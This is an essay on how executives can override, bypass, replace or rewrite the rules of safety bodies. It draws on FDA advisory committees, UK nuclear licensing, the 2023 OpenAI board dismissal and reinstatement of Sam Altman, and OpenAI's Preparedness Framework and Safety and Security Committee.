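# How executives can set aside safety bodies, and whether override rules restrain them

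## What an override provision is and what it is meant to cost

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews its most capable AI models and recommends safeguards before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by prolonging debate. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can make it without the group. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework but did not address this clause.

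Many companies and public agencies have a safety body similar to OpenAI's group. A safety body is a committee, board, trust or officer that judges whether a decision is safe or consistent with a stated mission. Most safety bodies work under someone who can overrule them. An override provision is the written rule that grants this power, either to proceed against the safety body's judgment or to cancel its decision. The override cost is any burdensome requirement or consequence for the person who makes the override, such as a written reason, publication, a fine or the resignation of colleagues. In the AI industry, override provisions usually appear in a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

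### Advice, a duty to reply and an approval right

The weakest safety bodies can only advise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, can convene panels of outside experts, along with patient and industry representatives, to vote on the question. The agency does not have to convene a panel or follow its vote. But the law requires the meetings to be open, so anyone can see when the agency and its advisers disagree.

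Advice carries more weight when those who reject it must explain why. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes every operator of a licensed nuclear site keep a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of the operator. According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, which its inspectors use, an operator that means to reject the committee's advice must notify the regulator as soon as practicable and explain why. It must also record its reasons in the minutes of the board or management meeting and share them with the committee's chair. A remark counts as advice only if ignoring it could do significant harm to nuclear safety or breach the licence, and the operator may reject lesser points without telling anyone outside. The wording of an objection in the minutes can therefore affect whether the operator must report rejecting it. Company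 codes often use a related device called "comply or explain", which lets a company depart from a rule if it discloses the departure and gives reasons.

An approval right lets a body block a decision by withholding its consent. In US drug research, for example, an ethics committee called an institutional review board examines the plan before researchers test a drug on people. Officials of the hospital or university can override the board only to be more cautious. Under the eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, they may stop research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not.

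### Who can overrule whom inside a company

Shareholders elect a company's board, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. A board committee therefore ranks above the chief executive, while a safety body made up of employees ranks below the executive it checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of twelve AI companies' policies, found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, and only Anthropic had a clear additional oversight body outside its board.

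Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to take proper care and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. A director who gives up profit for public safety may have to explain how that serves the company. This is easier in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. In Delaware, where many large US companies register, directors of such a company must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others whom its conduct materially affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so the structure gives directors more freedom to put safety first but does little to require it.

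Shares can come in classes with different rights, such as extra votes or the power to elect particular directors. Suppose a company has 10 million founder's shares with ten votes each and 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the shares but holds 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53%, which is enough to win any ordinary vote alone. A supermajority rule requires a larger share of the votes. If overruling the safety body takes 75%, the founder needs another 42.5 million votes, or about 47% of those held by everyone else. A founder who already held 80% of the votes could meet the same threshold alone, so how much a supermajority rule restrains a founder depends on who holds the votes.

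### Four ways round a safety body

In an open override, the most visible route, the executive asks the safety body for advice, hears its objection and goes ahead anyway. The FDA did this when it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) cites the fallout as an example of how an agency can harm its reputation by overruling advisers without adequate justification.

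Bypassing a safety body means going ahead without asking it. The FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later, the agency authorised that dose without reconvening the committee, so there was no second vote to overrule.

An executive can also replace the body by changing its members or dissolving it. Whether anyone can prevent this may depend on the courts. In October 2026 a US federal appeals court heard a dispute over health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointments to a vaccine policy committee. A lower court had stayed the appointments. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that parts of that order puzzled the appeals judges, and that one judge could not tell what authority it rested on.

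In a rule change, executives leave the safety body's members in place but amend the policy they apply, so that it permits the planned act. The body may then approve the act in good faith. This is perhaps the hardest of the four routes to judge from outside, because companies also have honest reasons to revise a policy as they learn more.

The British nuclear licence limits three less visible ways an operator could set aside its safety committee, which are bypassing it, changing its rules and replacing its members. The operator must refer certain matters to the committee, and the regulator can add to them. The operator also needs the regulator's agreement to change the committee's terms of reference. The protection against replacing members is weaker. The regulator can reject any new member, but the licence condition doesn't let it block removals and only requires that enough qualified members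 remain. All these protections depend on an outside regulator that the operator cannot dismiss.

### Why have an override at all

The usual first reason for an override provision is urgency, because a committee that meets every few weeks cannot help with a fault that needs a decision tonight. The nuclear rules keep the committee involved even in urgent cases. An operator may take advice on an urgent safety proposal outside a full meeting, from as many members as it can practicably reach, but must then put the matter to a proper meeting at the earliest opportunity. ONR tells inspectors that operators must not use this route for operational or commercial convenience. Urgency seems to justify consulting the committee faster more often than it justifies bypassing it.

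A better reason for an override is that safety bodies sometimes misjudge risks. If their approval is required and a refusal cannot be appealed, a false alarm can become a permanent stop. Some overrides are also more cautious than the advice they reject. Daval and colleagues recorded five new drugs that the FDA had not approved despite a favourable vote by its advisers, and two cases in which the agency sought the withdrawal of a cancer drug's approved use after its advisers had voted to keep it.

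To keep managers accountable, the nuclear regulator insists that the committee stay purely advisory. Its inspectors check that the terms of reference do not require members to agree, endorse or approve anything. Senior managers make the decisions and the operator remains responsible for safety. A manager who needed the committee's signature could later use it to deflect blame. The same argument applies to government. Voters can remove a minister who overrules an adviser, but they would have no such power over an adviser with the final say.

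The person who can override a safety body often has a conflict of interest, because they gain from going ahead. Safety bodies exist partly because such people judge badly under financial or schedule pressure. Holding them accountable afterwards is a poor remedy when the harm is irreversible. The power to override can do damage even if no one uses it. Members who expect to be overruled or removed may stop objecting, which is called anticipatory yielding, and outsiders may trust the company more than the body's actual powers justify.

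One response is to make overrides harder when a mistake would be more serious. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes ways to govern a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It recommends that the project's board decide lower-risk, reversible questions by simple majority and require a supermajority for consequential and potentially irreversible ones. Any member of staff worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, while longer pauses would need increasingly senior sign-off. A short halt would therefore be easy to start, but a mistaken one would not last long unless senior people agreed to extend it.

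### A simple model of the decision

Suppose an executive weighs only the personal consequences of an override. The executive will go ahead when

**G > H + C + (p × E)**

where G is the gain to the executive, H is the expected harm that the executive personally bears, C is the procedural cost (time, paperwork, votes), p is the chance that others find out and E is what exposure would cost. Expected harm means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

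In this example, which uses invented numbers, launching a product on time is worth 100 points to the executive. The launch has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does 10,000 points of damage, so the expected harm is 200, twice the gain. But the executive would bear only a tenth of the damage, so H, the executive's share of the expected harm, is 20. At first, an override requires only a short private memo. Later, the company requires the executive to publish each override with full reasons, which takes more work and ensures that the override becomes public.

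| Route | H | C | p × E | Total cost | Gain of 100 minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open override, private memo | 20 | 10 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 60 | +40 |
| Open override, publication | 20 | 25 | 1.0 × 60 = 60 | 105 | −5 |
| Bypass | 20 | 5 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 65 | +35 |
| Rule change | 20 | 40 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 70 | +30 |
| Replacement | 20 | 50 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 110 | −10 |

With the private memo, the executive chooses open override because it has the lowest cost, at 60. Publication raises that cost to 105, which is more than the launch is worth, but the launch goes ahead through bypass, which costs 65. The publication rule has therefore raised the lowest cost of launching by only 5 points. It stops launches worth between 60 and 65 to the executive and pushes the more valuable ones into a route on which nobody hears the objection. If the company then doubles the cost of being caught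 in a bypass, the cost of that route also rises to 105, and the executive turns to rule change at 70. In this model, the cost of the lowest-cost route restrains the executive, and it may have little to do with the cost written into the override provision.

High costs also prevent beneficial overrides. If the safety body is wrong and the launch is harmless, H falls to zero, but an open override with publication still costs 85. An executive with no other way to launch would therefore drop a safe launch worth 80.

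The model leaves out that H depends on the executive's own estimate of the risk. An executive who puts the chance of an accident at 0.2% will count 2 points of harm, while the safety body's figures imply 20. Having to write out a reason might change that estimate, which is a separate effect from making the paperwork tedious. The model also leaves out that some executives care about harm to other people, which makes H larger for them than the harm they would bear themselves.

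The FDA's record is compatible with a move from openly overriding its advisers to bypassing them. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a survey of the research literature, interprets this as a strategy in which the agency protects its reputation by not reconvening advisers before a controversial reversal. The data don't establish that motive. Daval and colleagues suggest more mundane explanations, including the expense of preparing meetings, greater reliance on internal reviews and disruption from the pandemic. The timing also rules out one version of the strategic explanation, in which the outcry over aducanumab caused the decline. The FDA approved that drug in June 2021, and meetings had already fallen to 18 in 2020.

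### Reading a record with no overrides

If a company reports that its chief executive has never overruled its safety body, the cost of an override may have deterred the executive. But the record would look the same if members dropped objections they expected the executive to overrule, or never objected because the executive had picked people who agreed. The company may also have kept overrides secret by reporting falsely or by defining an override narrowly.

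The same puzzle is better documented at the FDA. The agency's actions matched 262 (88%) of the 298 advisory votes that Daval and colleagues could compare. They give three possible explanations, which cannot be distinguished from the percentage alone: the advisers persuaded the agency, the advisers predicted its decision, or the agency arranged the committee to favour the decision it wanted.

Committees voted against approval in 66 of 219 votes on new drugs. A year after the vote, the agency had approved 8 of the 66, or 12%. By November 2022, it had approved 20 of 60, or a third, excluding votes that a later vote had superseded. The median wait for drugs that won approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. New evidence may have arrived during the longer wait, so many of the later approvals may not really be overrides, but the agency usually did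 not reconvene the advisers to ask them about the new evidence.

Another way to test whether the FDA stacks its panels is to compare permanent members with the temporary members it adds for particular meetings. If it did stack them, one might expect the temporary members to side with it more often. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* examined 88 meetings in which the two groups were almost equal in number. The temporary members' recommendation matched the agency's action in 87.5% of meetings and the permanent members' in 80.7%. The gap is in the direction that stacking would produce, but chance could easily account for it, since the 95% confidence interval runs from temporary members agreeing with the agency 5% less often than permanent members to 23% more often. This is weak evidence against heavy stacking and little evidence either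 way about mild stacking. The comparison also could not detect stacking if the agency chose both groups with equal care.

The strongest evidence that an override rule restrains a company's executives would be that they change their plans after the safety body objects. Overrides should also become rarer after overriding becomes more burdensome, while objections stay about as frequent and the company does not start bypassing the body or rewriting its rules. If members were holding back objections because they expected the executive to resist them, warnings in drafts would disappear from the final advice, or objections would fall after an executive overruled or removed someone. Members whose seats the executive does not control should then object more than members whose terms the executive renews. To check whether a body never objects even when it should, one could ask outside experts which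 of its past cases they would have objected to.

When overrides are secret, someone the executive does not control needs to keep a second record. For example, British nuclear operators must send their regulator a full and accurate account of every safety committee meeting, including any advice, within 14 days. The regulator can then compare the committee's objections with the rejections that operators report.

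## OpenAI, 2022–2023: a board dismisses its chief executive and is replaced

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no public explanation. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, later sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and people on both sides of the dismissal had to explain it under oath.

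### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity and did not have to earn investors a return. Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in all, had no vote on the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, testified that she had seen the organisation as "structured to resist pressure from investors". But Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

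By November 2023 the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. Removing Altman required four votes, so without Brockman's vote it needed all four of the remaining directors: McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

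OpenAI also had a Deployment Safety Board, a committee shared with Microsoft that was supposed to approve new models and features before release. The nonprofit board ranked far above this committee but relied heavily on Altman to learn what the committee had approved. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, quote her as saying the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

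### The alleged bypasses

In winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In deposition extracts published by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, McCauley confirmed that this was among the incidents behind the dismissal. If the allegation is right, Altman's statement harmed oversight more than an open override would have, because directors who believe a committee has approved something have no reason to ask about it.

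Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and the directors' complaint against Altman was that he had not told them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the episode among the red flags that led to his dismissal. The test also points to a weakness in sharing a safety body between two companies, since one can go ahead alone and the other may have commercial reasons not to object.

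The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she then made sure the Deployment Safety Board reviewed the model anyway.

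Murati's testimony is the strongest evidence because she spoke to both men. McCauley and Sutskever also described the incident, but their accounts add little independent support. McCauley had seen screenshots. Sutskever had put screenshots from Murati into a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He testified that he never spoke to Kwon and did not know whether the committee had reviewed the model. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

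Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the court a more serious version, in which Altman released the model without any safety review. Molo asked David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofits, about this version. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Molo's facts were true, but Murati testified that someone tried to skip the review and failed because a senior colleague asked OpenAI's lawyer.

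The directors had also learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. Toner, who found out from screenshots on Twitter, told the court she was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

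Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty in general terms. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that under cross-examination he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He told the jury "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026). In a brief quoted by Tech Brew, his lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but his suit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, so the verdict did not settle what Altman had told the directors about safety reviews.

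### Earlier struggles over board seats

The risk of soon losing their majority gave the directors another reason to act in November. In April 2023 Altman had emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold Poe, a product that used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner testified that the board had already discussed such conflicts and had agreed to exclude people closely involved with companies that trained their own competing models. Quora did not train any. Brockman then gave a different reason, which was that D'Angelo's position as both customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

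Toner inferred that the two men were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing them. However, a director whose company buys from OpenAI's rivals does have a conflict of interest that a chief executive could reasonably raise. The change of reason somewhat supports her inference, as does her testimony that Altman agreed to raise the communication problem with D'Angelo and never tried to solve it.

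The board also failed to agree on new members. It considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. In her deposition, Toner agreed that Altman had been dragging his feet and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock.

In October 2023, Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled it, criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, the six directors would have split three to three on dismissing him. The directors therefore risked being replaced, and losing their majority, if they waited to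 build a better case.

### Five days in November 2023

The independent directors had asked Sutskever to collect evidence. He sent them his memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". The four directors voted on 16 November and dismissed Altman the next day. In their statement, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples and did not mention the Deployment Safety Board. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, who then resigned.

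Resistance began at once. McCauley testified that she had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Executives met the directors and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not believe OpenAI was in them.

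Over the weekend the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

The directors had meanwhile lost Murati's support. Much of the evidence against Altman had come from her, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported from the trial exhibits that when Altman texted her to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she replied "Sam this is very bad". By Sunday she was working to bring him back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive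 of the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The count comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on Murati's later account of the crisis. Sutskever signed too, three days after he and his fellow directors announced the dismissal. He later testified that he changed sides because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed".

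Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman told the court that he had been willing to return only if the old board was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman also made concessions. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and he accepted an investigation into the events.

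### How the staff undid a lawful decision

OpenAI had no provision that let Altman, the employees, Microsoft or anyone else override the dismissal. The directors could lawfully have refused every demand and kept Shear in charge. They formally reversed their own decision and then left by agreement, but in substance they were replaced under pressure from people who had no formal power over the board.

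Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees made it easy for them to leave. Without such an offer, seven hundred people can rarely threaten to resign together, because each of them has to find another job. In a text exchange that Heath describes, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares included. The lower figure is about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though their holdings were very unequal. The staff stood to lose that money if OpenAI collapsed, unless Microsoft made up the loss. Either way, they had a strong reason to side with Altman, whether or not he had misled the board.

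The letter is therefore a poor guide to what the staff thought of the evidence, most of which they had not seen. Some signed for reasons unrelated to money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later left over its direction, feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft. She believed Microsoft would be even less committed to safety, according to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Although the letter threatened a move to Microsoft, she signed it in the hope of preventing one.

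Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI ran on as well as the capital, so it could keep OpenAI's work going with or without the nonprofit. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying at the time that the company was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. The structure that McCauley described protected the directors from investors' votes but did not stop an investor from hiring the staff.

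### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the outcome but not the full findings.

According to that summary, the old board acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but his conduct did not require it. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers also faulted the directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The new board expressed confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman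 back his board seat.

The finding about product safety and McCauley's deposition can both be true, though they seem to conflict. She confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the dismissal, and three of them concerned the Deployment Safety Board. A director may stop trusting a chief executive because he misreports safety reviews, without thinking that any model he released was dangerous. But a reader of the summary alone could easily and wrongly conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. The summary also left open whether Altman had made the statements about safety reviews that the directors objected to.

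McCauley doubted that Taylor could judge Altman impartially. Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the crisis, and she recalled that Taylor himself might have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict when D'Angelo interviewed him. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers. Zilis mainly complained that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. Only the full findings could resolve that complaint. Without them, the review is good evidence that the directors had the legal power to act and supports the criticism of their methods, but it is weak evidence on the alleged bypasses.

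### Could a better-prepared board have prevailed?

Much of the testimony suggests that the directors had a workable power to dismiss the chief executive and used it badly. Murati told the court that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had passed on serious allegations from Murati without checking them with the other people involved, and he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors appointed an interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision, then gave the staff an unsupported one-line accusation. Most employees had little to judge by except their trust in Altman and the value of their shares.

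The directors kept their plans secret because they believed that Altman would defeat any inquiry he knew about, and the earlier dispute over D'Angelo's seat made that fear reasonable. Toner put some of the blame on Murati. According to AIChief, Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." If Toner is right that Murati had this much influence, a public statement from her about GPT-4 Turbo might have changed the outcome, and the board could have asked her for one before it voted.

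Better preparation would not have removed the other pressures, however. The employees' shares would have been worth just as much, and Microsoft could still have hired them. A fuller explanation would probably have done little to change Campbell's mind, because she signed out of fear of Microsoft. If the directors had held firm and the staff had carried out their threat to leave, the board would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people built the same technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Toner could accept OpenAI's destruction as consistent with its mission, but its work would more likely have continued under a different owner. This is partly why Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they intended (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

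Toner and McCauley argued in a 2024 article for the Economist, described by Fortune (2024), that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. One failed dismissal by an inexperienced board can't establish that much, but it does support the narrower conclusion that the board could use its power to dismiss Altman only with the public support of senior executives who worked for him. Careful preparation might have won that support, and may have come close to doing so with Murati. But a safety body that needs the consent of the chief executive's own team is much weaker than its legal powers suggest, and employees with valuable shares and a standing job offer elsewhere can withdraw that consent within days.

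## OpenAI since 2023: who can overrule the safety advisers

Within a month of Altman's return, OpenAI published the first version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Two bodies now check safety decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, advises the chief executive, who can overrule it with few consequences. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, can stop a release. No published rule lets the chief executive overrule the committee, but it depends on the company for information, and Altman sits on the nonprofit's board.

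### From the advisory group to the chief executive

The current framework dates from April 2025. It remained the foundation of OpenAI's safety policy when OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new laws. Staff test each major model and report the results to the advisory group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold in any of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of such harm by an unprecedented route.

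A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. The advisory group reviews a staff report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accept any remaining risk.

The chief executive also appoints the members of the safety advisory group for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf. If he dislikes a member's advice, he can let that member's term expire. As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and he decides on them. One person can therefore reject the group's advice, decide without asking for it, replace its members and rewrite the policy they apply.

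OpenAI's chief executive faces almost no formal consequences for rejecting the safety advisers' recommendation. Under the framework, he does not have to give them his reasons, whereas a British nuclear operator would. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not to reveal whether the advisers objected. Employees are more likely to find out, because any of them may ask for a summary of the recommendation, although OpenAI can limit how much highly sensitive information it shares. Employees forced the old board to take Altman back in 2023, so their disapproval could weaken his position, but only if they ask for the summary and then object.

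The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course, as long as it knows what he decided. The first version of the framework did more to keep the board informed. Under the rules that OpenAI (2023) adopted, the advisory group's chair had to share each case with the board as well as the chief executive. A dedicated Preparedness team of technical staff sent the board a monthly report, and the chief executive had to consult the board when he appointed the group's members. The 2025 version lets the board's committee review decisions and demand reports, but it drops the automatic copies, the monthly report and the consultation. In 2022 the directors had relied on Altman to learn what a safety body had approved, and under the 2025 version the board could more easily come to depend on the chief executive in a similar way. Both versions give the chief executive the same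 power to act without the advisory group.

The limits on models also changed. In 2023 OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Staff were to check this by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI later called that method flawed, and there is a good argument for dropping it, because monitoring users or restricting access can reduce a danger without changing what the model can do. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is a better test, but it depends more on judgment, and the chief executive's judgment is final. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, praises the clearer structure but notes that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and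 concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also weakened other promises. In 2023 it said qualified outsiders would audit its test results. It now says it will work with outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. It also stopped giving priority to safety drills, which its safety advisers were meant to call at least once a year. But it made one definition stricter. In 2023 a model could count as Critical for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025 it was enough to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model would reach the threshold sooner.

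### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to a competitor. Under the marginal-risk clause, if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, with enough published information to support that claim.

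Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks. A rival then releases an equally capable model that stops only 50. Most attackers would use the rival's model, so OpenAI could let its rate fall to 80 and add little harm, while sparing legitimate users many mistaken refusals. The argument works only if the two models are interchangeable to an attacker. If OpenAI's model is better at some kinds of attack, or if the rival later fixes its safeguards, the lower rate does add harm. The third condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far it may lower its safeguards still depends on how weak that developer's are.

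The clause is a form of comply or explain because it requires public acknowledgement, and it is the only part of the framework that requires OpenAI to disclose a weaker standard. OpenAI may be able to avoid that disclosure. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the risk that other companies' models have created, and the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose how much this influenced the result. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker protection because of a rival's model without anyone invoking the clause.

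### A committee with an approval right

The Safety and Security Committee got firmer legal support in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan. They agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee can also demand further protection, and can halt a release even where the risk thresholds would permit it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. This power does not depend on the Preparedness Framework, so if the chief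 executive loosened the framework's thresholds, the advisory group would have to apply the looser ones, but the committee could still halt a release.

The agreements also require the committee's members and the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, has held the post since before the reorganisation. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

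The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The British nuclear licence gives stronger protection by requiring the regulator's consent to such changes, but the attorney general could oppose a change in court after receiving notice. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the agreement, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

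The extent of those powers is less clear. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, points out that OpenAI has not published a September 2024 document that defines part of the committee's authority. The agreement describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", but the public does not know what that practice was. In a later report, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract itself, not even whether it was still in force. Outsiders can be fairly sure that the committee may stop a public release, but they can't tell whether its approval right also covers a training run or a model that only OpenAI's staff use.

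The committee's independence depends largely on the nonprofit's board. Nine of its ten directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The company's shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove Kolter this way because he is not on the company's board. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority and could presumably change that authority or the committee's membership, subject to the notice rule. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the nonprofit's ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

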